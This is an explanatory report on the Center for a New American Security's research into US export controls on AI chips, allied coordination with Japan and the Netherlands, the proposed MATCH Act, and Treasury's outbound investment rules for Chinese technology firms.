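# CNAS research on export controls and technology protection for AI chips

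## The CNAS program and the controls it studies

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank, founded in 2007, that works on defense and foreign policy. CNAS describes its proposals as bipartisan and counts the experts it has sent into government among its achievements. Its Energy, Economics, and Security program studies how the United States uses economic tools such as sanctions, tariffs and export controls. Much of that work concerns how to keep China from buying or building the chips that advanced artificial intelligence runs on.

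According to CNAS's *Energy, Economics & Security* page, Emily Kilcrease directs the program and Geoffrey Gertz is a senior fellow in it. Kilcrease started her government career at the Department of the Interior, according to the biography in her *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), and then oversaw the Commerce Department's work on CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risks. She later joined the National Security Council staff as a director for international trade, investment and development, and then served as a deputy assistant US trade representative. That last job focused on investment but also involved export controls.

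Some of the CNAS papers on AI chips come from another group, the Technology and National Security Program, whose staff work more on the technology itself. CNAS (2023), a set of staff comments on new chip rules, shows this division of labor. Tim Fist, of the technology program, analyzed the formula that decides which chips need a license. Kilcrease wrote about allied support, cloud computing and US firms' ability to compete worldwide. Vivek Chilukuri, the technology program's director, argued more bluntly that the United States cannot stop China from getting advanced chips and can only slow it down.

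CNAS takes no institutional positions and does not lobby, and its papers and testimony present only their authors' views. In *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, for example, Kilcrease (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee that she was speaking in a personal capacity. CNAS says that individuals, corporations, foundations and governments fund it, and that corporate partners get access to its experts. On its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it commits to spending gifts as their donors wish, while in its papers it states that it keeps sole editorial control. InfluenceWatch, in its *Center for a New American Security* profile, lists the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the State Department among the donors that gave $500,000 or more in fiscal 2020. Smith Richardson also funded Kilcrease's 2026 paper.

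CNAS publishes the names of all its donors every year, so readers can check the list for chip and AI companies, which gain or lose sales when the rules change. Its staff page lists an adjunct senior fellow in Kilcrease's program, also a member of the CNAS board of advisors, who is an executive at Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that buys AI chips in bulk. It is hard to say whether such an industry tie would favor stricter or looser controls, since a cloud company may welcome rules that hold back Chinese rivals but resent rules that limit its own data centers abroad.

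### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, users or uses, or that requires a license first. It also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The controls discussed here apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. They are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the US government act alone or with other countries for purposes that range from stopping the spread of weapons to preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a paper from CNAS's technology program, points out that the act treats controls shared with other countries as generally more effective in the long run.

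The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules and decides on license applications, in coordination with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Its Commerce Control List describes items in technical terms and sets the licensing policy for each. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the government considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them an item on the Commerce Control List, and sometimes other items, needs a license.

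A seller therefore has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If the answers call for a license, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the request under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case by case. That choice can matter more than the listing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, the telecommunications company, and SMIC, China's most important chip manufacturer, in about six months from November 2020. Huawei was on the Entity List throughout, and SMIC joined it during that period. (A license permits a sale; it does not show that the sale took place.)

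Companies can also avoid controls that list firms by name by reorganizing. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed buying from US suppliers.

### What the October 2022 controls restricted

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying big arrays of numbers, and developers spread this work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. So it matters both how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to the others. The same is true of supercomputers, which militaries also use.

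On October 7, 2022, BIS added entries to the Commerce Control List for certain advanced chips, items used in supercomputers, and chipmaking equipment, which could be used to make substitutes for the controlled chips. BIS also revised the terms for 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made items produced with US technology. A temporary general license let companies keep producing items for use outside China. Macau came under the controls in January 2023.

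The chip entry covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by basing the controls on a chip's total processing performance and its "performance density" (performance divided by the area of silicon) instead of the speed of the link.

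Fist thought the new method was reasonable but saw a way around it. The formula uses the area of all the logic on the chip, including parts that do nothing for AI, so a designer could lower the performance density by adding idle silicon. For example, a hypothetical chip that scores 4,000 on 800 square millimeters has a density of 5. Enlarging it to 1,000 square millimeters without changing its performance would lower the density to 4. This workaround is limited because padding doesn't reduce total performance, which BIS also considers.

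### From the military buyer to the whole country

Dual-use controls traditionally depended on whether a sale would help a military. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS once waived license requirements for sales to Chinese military companies if the items were for non-military uses, then tightened that policy in 2020 with a list of military end users. The October 2022 controls dropped that test for the most advanced items. Above a set technical threshold, they apply to every buyer in China, so a hospital chain that wants H100s to read X-rays faces the same restriction as a missile laboratory. Below the threshold, the hospital can buy chips, but the laboratory may still face Entity List restrictions.

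China's policy of military-civil fusion prompted the change. The policy merges civilian and military industry so that commercial progress in chips, AI or quantum computing also serves the armed forces. Kilcrease told the Senate that this made it hard to clearly distinguish commercial buyers from military ones. BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, and Chinese rules push firms in strategic sectors into partnerships with state-tied companies. The older test depended on facts about the buyer that US officials often could not get, and a computer used to train a shopping assistant can later run weapons simulations.

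The country-wide test requires only facts about the chip, which are much easier to get. Its drawbacks are that the technical threshold must change whenever chip designs do, as the A800 showed, and that harmless buyers lose access along with dangerous ones. Kilcrease told the senators that the approach treats China's further progress in these fields as a security risk in itself, whatever the use. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described the aim as keeping "as large a lead as possible."

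The thinking behind the controls dates back to the Cold War, when a Pentagon advisory panel under J. Fred Bucy doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian uses inside the Soviet bloc. The panel's report advised controlling design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished goods. Kilcrease sees the same logic in the 2022 controls, and the same difficulty: once officials regard a country as a threat, almost any export to it can look dangerous, and the reasoning sets no limit on what to control. The Biden administration responded with the slogan "small yard, high fence," meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Kilcrease counters that the small yard "contained all the most important technology."

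In 2024 she asked Congress to find out whether the country-wide controls worked and to make the administration say which other sectors might face controls next. She did not ask Congress to repeal the existing ones. It was already clear that a control on shipping chips does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting them over the internet. Commerce has since issued a rule on this kind of remote access, which is the subject of *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026).

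### Ends, ways and means

Kilcrease's larger complaint in that testimony was that the government as a whole had no strategy stating what economic relationship it wanted with China and how its tools would together bring it about. The Defense Department had just published a strategy for the defense industrial base, Commerce was reportedly preparing one on national security, and Treasury had issued one for sanctions in 2021. She said that what passed for strategy tended to be a "greatest hits list" of things agencies were already doing.

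She offered a framework that CNAS had developed in research on sanctioning China during a conflict. "Ends" are the desired state of relations among the economies of the US, its partners and the adversary. "Ways" are the methods of pressure, including export controls. "Means" are, unusually, defined as US capacity, relative to others, in the economic activity concerned. For chips, that would be the American share of chip design and chipmaking equipment rather than the budget of BIS.

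Kilcrease uses older, "legacy" chips to show what goes wrong without such a plan. By blocking advanced chips, the United States gave China a reason to invest heavily in simpler ones, but the US had not prepared for a surge of cheap imports. More export controls would not help, because China already has the technology. Tariffs, import restrictions and government purchasing rules might help, but other offices handle those. Kilcrease wanted full-time planning staff in the economic agencies, and new offices to measure what the controls achieve and what they cost US firms.

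The framework is a useful checklist, but it leaves out the hardest part. The goal of "as large a lead as possible" gives no way to tell when the lead is large enough or when the downsides of extending it have become too great.

### When pressure works

In her April 2026 paper, Kilcrease tried to fill that gap with evidence. She reviewed 20 cases of US economic pressure, from the Cuban embargo to President Trump's tariffs, gave each an overall rating and scored it on 11 criteria such as clear goals and allied support. Four of the cases involve what she calls technology denial, in which export controls are the main instrument.

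| Technology denial case | Rating | What Kilcrease stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc | Mixed | Raised Soviet costs; leaked through weak enforcement |
| Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, from 2018 | Mixed | Hurt Huawei; Washington never settled on a goal |
| AI and chip controls on China, from 2020 | Success | Built on a real chokepoint; may not last |
| Controls on Russia, from 2022 | Failure | Ordinary chips were too widely traded to control |

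Most sanctions try to change the target's mind, whereas denial is meant to leave it with fewer capabilities in a future crisis. Nobody expected China to give up on a stronger military in return for chips, so the usual advice about offering relief for good behavior hardly applies. For Kilcrease, the most important factor is a chokepoint, meaning a technology that the United States and a handful of other producers control. Advanced chips and the tools to make them qualify, but the common microelectronics found in Russian weapons do not.

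The best evidence for the "success" rating is that China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Kilcrease cites press reports of a Chinese prototype that might, on an optimistic estimate, produce working chips by 2030, and she thinks a full replacement would take China more than a decade. Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's 2025 model are evidence against the rating. The phone had a 7-nanometer chip that SMIC should hardly have been able to make under the controls, and the model seemed comparable to those of the leading US laboratories. Kilcrease replies that both relied partly on US technology, and that the Chinese firms would probably have moved even faster with free access.

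That is plausible, but nobody can observe how China would have developed with free access. The controls may also have pushed private Chinese firms, many of which preferred American products, toward domestic suppliers, who now learn by doing. Kilcrease takes this possibility seriously and leaves the question open.

The rating depends on which goal is used. In her history of the controls, Kilcrease writes that Washington wanted to prevent China from developing its own ability to make advanced chips, but when she compares the cases, she credits the controls with delaying it. Delay is the easier goal to meet, and the record supports it fairly well, but prevention looks much more doubtful after the 7-nanometer chip. The ratings are also her own qualitative judgments, which she checked with other experts, and they record whether a goal was met, even if something other than economic pressure caused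 the outcome.

She draws nine principles from the cases. Three are strategic and call for officials to write down, before acting, what would count as winning (a theory of victory), what would show that the effort is not working (a theory of failure) and what the United States will refrain from doing (a theory of restraint). The other six concern execution and include expecting the target to adapt, adjusting the pressure continually and funding enforcement. Some of the wording fits sanctions better than chips, since her theory of victory is about how pressure will alter the target's political incentives. The equivalent for chip controls, which she does not supply, would be a number of years of delay and a reason those years matter militarily.

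The principle that bears most immediately on chips is that overall economic leverage matters more than any single chokepoint. In the fall of 2025, BIS moved to extend the Entity List automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which could have added more than 20,000 Chinese entities. Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in products from consumer goods to fighter jets, and Washington suspended its rule. Kilcrease concludes that denial efforts may last longer if they stay below the level that provokes a strong Chinese response. She also thinks the second Trump administration was wrong to ease controls on AI chips. These positions are compatible only if controls can be strict enough to work without provoking such a response, and China's growing readiness to retaliate has been making that harder.

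## The 2022 chip controls and the need for allies

The United States imposed the October 2022 controls without the support of any other country, although foreign companies make much of the equipment that an advanced chip factory needs. Three months later, in the War on the Rocks article *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), Kilcrease called acting alone a gamble.

Kilcrease argued that US companies dominated the machinery for making advanced chips and the design of the graphics processors that AI runs on, so China could not quickly replace what it had lost. But a major South Korean company called the controls "painful," and European officials rebuked Washington for dictating export policy. Foreign companies that make something close to a banned American product also have a strong commercial reason to sell it to Chinese customers who can no longer buy the American version.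 Such sales, known as backfilling, weaken the controls and shift business from US firms to their rivals. Kilcrease concluded that the American lead would erode unless the main producers in Europe and Asia adopted similar controls. She wanted Washington to begin with the most important chokepoints and the products where backfilling was most likely.

A country that sells a technology can use the threat of stopping as leverage, but it loses that leverage once it stops selling. Kilcrease thought the Biden administration had bet that holding China back now was worth more than keeping the leverage for a later crisis.

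Kilcrease cites satellites as a precedent. The United States restricted exports of satellite technology to China but Europe did not, so European firms helped China advance. In her 2024 testimony, she called such cases "the worst of both worlds," because American companies lose revenue while China loses very little.

Her first premise needs some qualification. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, and Japanese firms also make important tools, so allies held chokepoints from the start. This strengthens the case for allied support, which US officials also accepted. After the October 2022 announcement, one told Reuters that the unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us." Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston quote the remark in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export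 Controls* (2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Washington does have a way to block some backfilling without asking allies: the foreign direct product rule, which BIS widened in October 2022.

The US added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, but companies could still sell it most foreign-made commercial goods from outside the US. In 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei. Under that rule, a chip counts as a product of US technology if it was made with American machines or design software. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs US permission to sell such a chip to Huawei, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

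The 2020 rule applied to foreign-made chips for Huawei if they were produced with US equipment or software. A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign goods that contain American content. Nearly every chip factory uses some US equipment or software, so the 2020 rule drastically cut Huawei's supply. This approach would not work in an industry where American tools are less common.

There are several of these rules, each written for particular products and buyers. The United States used them against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and again in the October 2022 controls. In December 2024 BIS went much further, claiming authority over certain foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip. It counted a chip as US-origin if an American machine had helped make it. Allen and Goldston read that definition as covering effectively every chip on earth.

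Kilcrease doubted that the rules were achieving their aim. Huawei responded to the 2020 rule by investing in its own chips, and the 7-nanometer processor in its 2023 phone was one result. Russia, meanwhile, still had access to a "disconcerting level" of Western chips. The 2020 rule met its immediate goal of cutting Huawei off from foreign suppliers, but it failed to keep the company from finding a domestic substitute. The Russian case mostly involved ordinary chips, where Washington had no chokepoint.

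Enforcement is hard in either case, since US investigators have to find out when one foreign company sells another a product with nothing American in it. Allies also resent the US applying its laws on their territory.

The rule may even weaken the American position it depends on. If the Taiwanese factory replaced its American machines and software with Dutch and Japanese ones, the US would lose its legal claim over the chip. Kilcrease calls this "designing out." It is legal, and US toolmakers would lose sales everywhere, including in countries nobody wants to restrict. She expected it to take years because the technology is so complex, so a review soon after a new rule might show no damage.

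For this reason she wanted Congress to order an evaluation of these rules in particular. It would examine whether Chinese firms were getting controlled chips illegally, whether the rules had spurred Chinese innovation, and whether factories outside China were dropping US tools. She also proposed new evaluation offices, modeled on the one the Treasury already had for the economic effects of sanctions.

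She also asked for a study of whether Commerce could publish more export data. Exporters already report every shipment to China of an item on the Commerce Control List, but BIS releases very little of this data. Outside researchers have to estimate the flows from tariff codes, which do not match the control categories. Aggregated figures could protect business secrets and still show, for example, whether sales of a class of equipment fell after a new rule. They would help least with the foreign direct product rule, because US export reports do not include sales from Taiwan to China.

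### What Japan and the Netherlands did

In 2018, four years before the chip controls, the first Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a wider arrangement. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their planned export controls in March. Japan's controls, on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

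Chinese companies used the interval to stock up. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of those machines may have been for ordinary expansion, but the timing and origin of the imports suggest stockpiling.

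Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, considered the arrangement a political success because three governments had coordinated controls in peacetime, outside the usual international bodies, over a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear security case, and the goodwill the Biden administration had built with allies, partly through joint action against Russia. But she called it "a single tactical victory" because Japan and the Netherlands never matched all of the American controls. For example, the United States bars its citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, while Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep working in advanced Chinese factories.

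In Senate testimony in February 2023, former Commerce official Kevin Wolf had identified other gaps. The allies would not restrict named companies as the Entity List does, and they would not control items that China needs to build its own chipmaking equipment. US licensing officials start from a presumption of denial for many of these sales, but Japan reportedly did not.

One explanation is legal. Kilcrease told the Senate that most allies can only adopt controls agreed in international export control regimes and have no easy way to act alone. The main regime for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War committee that coordinated Western controls on the Soviet bloc. Its members, including Russia, must agree unanimously, and a new item can take up to three years to reach its control list. Its founding document also rules out targeting any one state.

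Allen and Goldston found that allies have more freedom than this suggests. EU law lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used that power in 2023. Japan relied on a 1949 trade law. Allies mostly lack the other American tools.

| Type of control | United States | Allies, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can apply to China alone | Can add goods unilaterally, but almost never for China alone |
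| Named buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chip and AI firms | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions |
| Uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | Includes help with advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only, though South Korea and Taiwan also use other laws |

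No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. In 2019, for example, when Japan began to require licenses for sending certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rules did not cover.

Kilcrease was therefore right about most of the legal toolkit but too pessimistic about lists. Law cannot fully explain the Dutch and Japanese delay in 2023, since both governments ended up using powers they already had. Allen and Goldston consider willingness and enforcement capacity just as important. Kilcrease also mentioned both in her testimony, saying that allies see the Chinese threat differently and tend to have smaller staffs and less intelligence to work with. Her proposed remedies included a new regime for strategic technologies, wider economic security agreements, and help for allies in strengthening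 their own laws so that they could join temporary coalitions. Key partners were skeptical of any new formal regime.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close these gaps. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of its technology program, endorsed the bill that month.

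They point out that even successfully smuggled chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a machine that makes chips keeps adding to the supply. Allied firms could still sell Chinese factories some older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips, and ASML and others were still servicing machines already in China. Experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without that servicing.

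The bill would stop companies from selling critical tools to advanced Chinese factories or servicing them there. These tools include cryogenic etching systems and deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines. The bill's targets include SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Factories in China that US or allied companies control could still buy the tools.

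The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text from the same month, sets out how the US would press allies to match its controls. US agencies would have 90 days to identify chokepoint equipment, meaning tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask the supplier countries to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that every supplier country had done so or give Congress a list of those that had not. Commerce would then apply US controls to equipment from the listed countries, either through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components inside. It could delay this once, by up to 60 days.

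A country that later aligned its rules could get the US controls lifted, and one that then weakened its rules would face the controls again. The act would expire after five years. The deadline has varied between versions, and Egan and Nie describe one of 150 days. The 240-day version would give Chinese buyers longer to stockpile than they had in 2023. To limit this risk, the text requires steps against stockpiling before any extension.

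This threat is more conditional than the 2020 Huawei rule. It resembles what BIS did in December 2024, when it left open a future exemption for South Korea if Seoul adopted equivalent controls, but it still relies on the tool that Kilcrease warned about. Egan and Nie admit the diplomatic harm but call it justified. They reason that alliances have already absorbed major shocks from US trade policy and that one more firm step is unlikely to break them. This reasoning is in tension with Kilcrease's account of 2023, in which goodwill helped produce the agreement, and allies that have been through several shocks may be less patient with another.

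Egan and Nie do not discuss designing out, in which foreign companies remove US technology from their products to avoid US controls. The bill's breadth would make this difficult, because the House text covers foreign equipment containing chips presumed to be made with US technology. ASML would need to find chips from a factory with no American tools, and hardly any such factories exist. But the bill's breadth also gives foreign companies a reason to want them.

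Egan and Nie are more sympathetic to allies on fairness. Washington is asking ASML to give up Chinese revenue while American firms can still sell some advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Nie say the United States should tighten its own chip controls if it wants real support. They add that the controls look negotiable to allies because the administration is open to business with China and Congress sends a different message. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, also from April 2026, contrasts this with earlier practice, when officials adjusted controls in response to threats or technical change and did not trade them away in negotiations.

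European governments have objected to the US bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also said that Europe's existing controls had no leakage, but this doesn't address the bill's main target, which is sales and servicing that European rules allow.

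As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not law. In July, members of Congress moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of three chip-export bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the MATCH Act, with its 150-day deadline for allies, among the provisions Congress is trying to pass through the defense bill before its year-end recess. The report puts China's share of ASML's net sales at about 20% and cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions could reduce the company's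 2028 revenue by 10%.

### Older chips and trade agreements

The thresholds in the controls help explain the Chinese push into older chips that Kilcrease described to the Senate. The October 2022 rules on chip production applied to logic chips of 16 nanometers or below and to certain advanced memory chips. Chinese companies making older chips could still buy most of their equipment abroad, so it was easier to spend Beijing's subsidies on factories for those chips. Cars, appliances and many weapons use them. If cheap Chinese imports drive foreign competitors out of business, the United States could end up depending on China for older chips.

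Export controls are of little use for this problem. Kilcrease and Gertz have proposed a sectoral agreement on semiconductors, a trade agreement confined to that industry. Coordination matters for much the same reason as with export controls. If the United States alone puts tariffs on older Chinese chips, the producers can sell them elsewhere, and many will still reach American buyers inside finished goods. A group of countries with common import rules could close more of those routes and would offer non-Chinese factories a larger market. Allies might also give up sales to China more readily if they got something in return.

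Gertz examined US trade deals that commit partners to align with American economic security measures and concluded in *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation* (2026) that a binding promise "provides no guarantee of on-the-ground policy alignment." For example, a government can copy the American export control list exactly and then approve most license applications. The House text of the MATCH Act tries to prevent this by judging allies on their licensing practices as well as their control lists, but US officials would have to monitor foreign licensing decisions to apply that test.

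### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the controls think allied support would not solve the underlying problem. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Charles Wessner argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. He wants targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation. An earlier CSIS paper by Wessner and colleagues, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), accepts the security case for denying China the most advanced technology but describes an "all-out effort" by Beijing to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.

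Kilcrease leaves open whether the controls pushed Chinese firms toward domestic suppliers, but Daniel Castro argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Tech Policy Press, June 2026) that they helped convince officials and companies that self-sufficiency was no longer optional. A network of software tools, networking equipment and AI developers is now forming around Chinese chips. This shift would be hard to reverse, because a company that has rebuilt its software for a domestic chip has less reason to switch back even if Washington lifts the ban.

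Egan and Nie reply that China made self-reliance a goal long before the controls. Its *Made in China 2025* plan dates from 2015, and Beijing has since put tens of billions of dollars into the industry. They concede that the controls intensified this effort but say that China still cannot make advanced chips at scale. They also argue that continued sales help China become independent, because Chinese engineers learn from foreign machines and from the technicians who service them.

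This answers only part of the objection. Egan and Nie are talking about knowledge, which a ban on servicing would restrict, while Castro is talking about demand. A Chinese toolmaker with an inferior machine struggles to find buyers while ASML's is available. Once ASML leaves, the toolmaker gains a captive market, and with it the revenue and factory experience to improve. Tighter controls could therefore speed up learning from experience even as they slow learning through servicing.

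The evidence on Chinese chip production so far favors the delay argument. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with the Cold War controls, cites reports that Chinese chipmakers faced equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips. But those are early effects, and Wessner's claim is about who leads in the long run. Kilcrease's position is closer to Wessner's than the debate suggests, since she also expects unilateral controls to weaken with time and praised the US push to subsidize domestic chipmaking. They differ mainly over how long allied controls can delay China, which her proposed evaluation office would have to estimate.

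## Screening investment in Chinese technology and in US AI companies

Export controls can keep machines and chip designs out of China, but an American investor can help a Chinese chip company without sending it either. In *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), Kilcrease and Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who teaches international studies at Indiana University, pointed out that no US law then stopped Americans from investing in Huawei, which had been on the Entity List for three years. CNAS published the paper with the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank.

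Their main example is a chip factory. Besides the right machines, making good chips in large volumes requires managing a complicated supply chain, keeping skilled workers and finding a strategy for a highly competitive market. Few companies can do all of this, and an American investor who knows how can pass that knowledge on to a Chinese partner. Export controls cover the technical part of such a deal, but BIS couldn't put general management skill on a list of controlled items.

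Congress took up a related problem in 2018, when lawmakers worried about American joint ventures in China. They treated it as a matter of technology transfer and strengthened export controls. A later bill would have required reviews of investments abroad for their effect on US supply chains, but Congress left it out of the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought supply chains were the wrong target, because blocking a factory in China does not make an American one profitable. They wanted investment controls to slow China's own development of sensitive technology, though they said the controls could not stop it.

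They set out five principles. The controls should target the deals with the highest security risk, be clear enough for investors to apply themselves, avoid duplicating other tools, match the government's capacity to run them, and leave room for allies to adopt similar controls.

### Which investments to cover

In her January 2024 Senate testimony, Kilcrease proposed that the government focus on investments that meet three criteria: they bring management expertise or other industrial know-how, they go into critical technology sectors in China, and they may advance China's own capabilities in areas relevant to national security.

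Suppose an American venture fund buys 10 percent of a Chinese company that designs AI chips. The fund takes a seat on the board, helps recruit executives and introduces the company to customers and later investors. This deal meets all three parts of the test. A few years later the company goes public, and an American pension fund buys a sliver of its shares on the stock exchange. The sector and the technology are the same, but the pension fund brings no expertise, so its purchase fails the first part. (Unless the company is issuing new shares, it doesn't even get the money.)

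Kilcrease calls the venture fund's contribution "smart money." China has plenty of capital of its own, so she argues that passive investment is the easiest kind to replace. At the time, Treasury's list of companies in China's military-industrial complex only barred Americans from trading those companies' public securities. It could therefore have blocked the pension fund's investment but not the venture fund's, which was harder to replace.

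In her *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Bauerle Danzman warned that formal rights are a poor guide to an investor's influence in China, where investors often exercise it informally. A fund could give up its board seat and lend money or sell consulting instead. She wanted the rules to cover any investor who controls the company, holds certain governance rights, takes part in substantive decisions or provides services such as management advice.

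Kilcrease proposed three main instruments:

- **Mandatory notification.** Investors would report deals with Chinese companies whose products would need a US export license if they were American. Existing data reveal little about private deals, so at first even passive investors would have to report.
- **Bans by technology.** Americans could not invest in Chinese companies that develop embargoed military items, advanced chips or the most capable AI systems. The reasoning is that nobody should be able to finance in China what they may not sell there.
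- **Restrictions on named companies.** Treasury's military-industrial list would grow to cover private stakes as well as public securities. Kilcrease saw this as a supplement, because officials can only list a company after they have noticed it, and its owners can then set up a new one.

The two researchers seem to have changed their minds about whether the government should review individual investments in Chinese chip companies. Their 2022 paper recommended starting such reviews after 12 to 18 months of notifications, much as CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American companies. In January 2024, in *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers*, Kilcrease called such a process "cumbersome and unnecessary." Bauerle Danzman explained that US officials know far less about a Chinese startup than about an American one, and have little power to make the Chinese startup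 cooperate. A fixed ban avoids that problem by leaving the investor to find out what the company does.

### From executive order to statute

On August 9, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment. It named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered chips, quantum technology and AI. In *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024), Kilcrease said the order matched her advice in many ways. She also asked for restrictions on named companies, a ban based on the computing power behind an AI system, a clearer definition of the benefits of smart money, and less reach over foreign investors.

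Treasury's final rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, bans some investments and requires notice of others, depending on the technology. The venture fund in the example would face a ban or a notice requirement, depending on how advanced the company's chips were. The pension fund could go ahead because the rule exempts publicly traded securities. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that this exemption doesn't apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

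The order relied on emergency powers, and a later president could have revoked it. Kilcrease wanted Congress to pass a law instead, and in December 2025 it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, both of which she had suggested considering. It also extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it.

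The 2025 rule stays in force until Treasury replaces it. On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a replacement, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, with comments due by December 7. The final version is due by March 13, 2027.

| Recommendation | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with no case-by-case review | Adopted | Kept |
| A statute behind the program | No; based on emergency powers | Yes; based on the COINS Act |
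| Broad notification, at first including passive investments | Partly; certain chip and AI deals, with listed shares exempt | More chip deals, but stock purchases still exempt |
| An AI ban based on computing power | Adopted, alongside a ban based on use | Replaced by a ban covering all AI developers |
| Restrictions on named companies | Partly | Wider; more lists turn a notifiable deal into a banned one |
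| Foreign reach only to prevent evasion | Partly | Wider reach |

The last row is debatable. The current rule covers foreign companies that Americans control, and it forbids Americans from knowingly directing a foreign company's deal that they could not lawfully make themselves. Both provisions can be defended as ways to prevent evasion, which Kilcrease accepted. The proposal goes further. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), an American executive at a European company would have to notify Treasury personally of certain deals he or she directs, even if no American money is involved.

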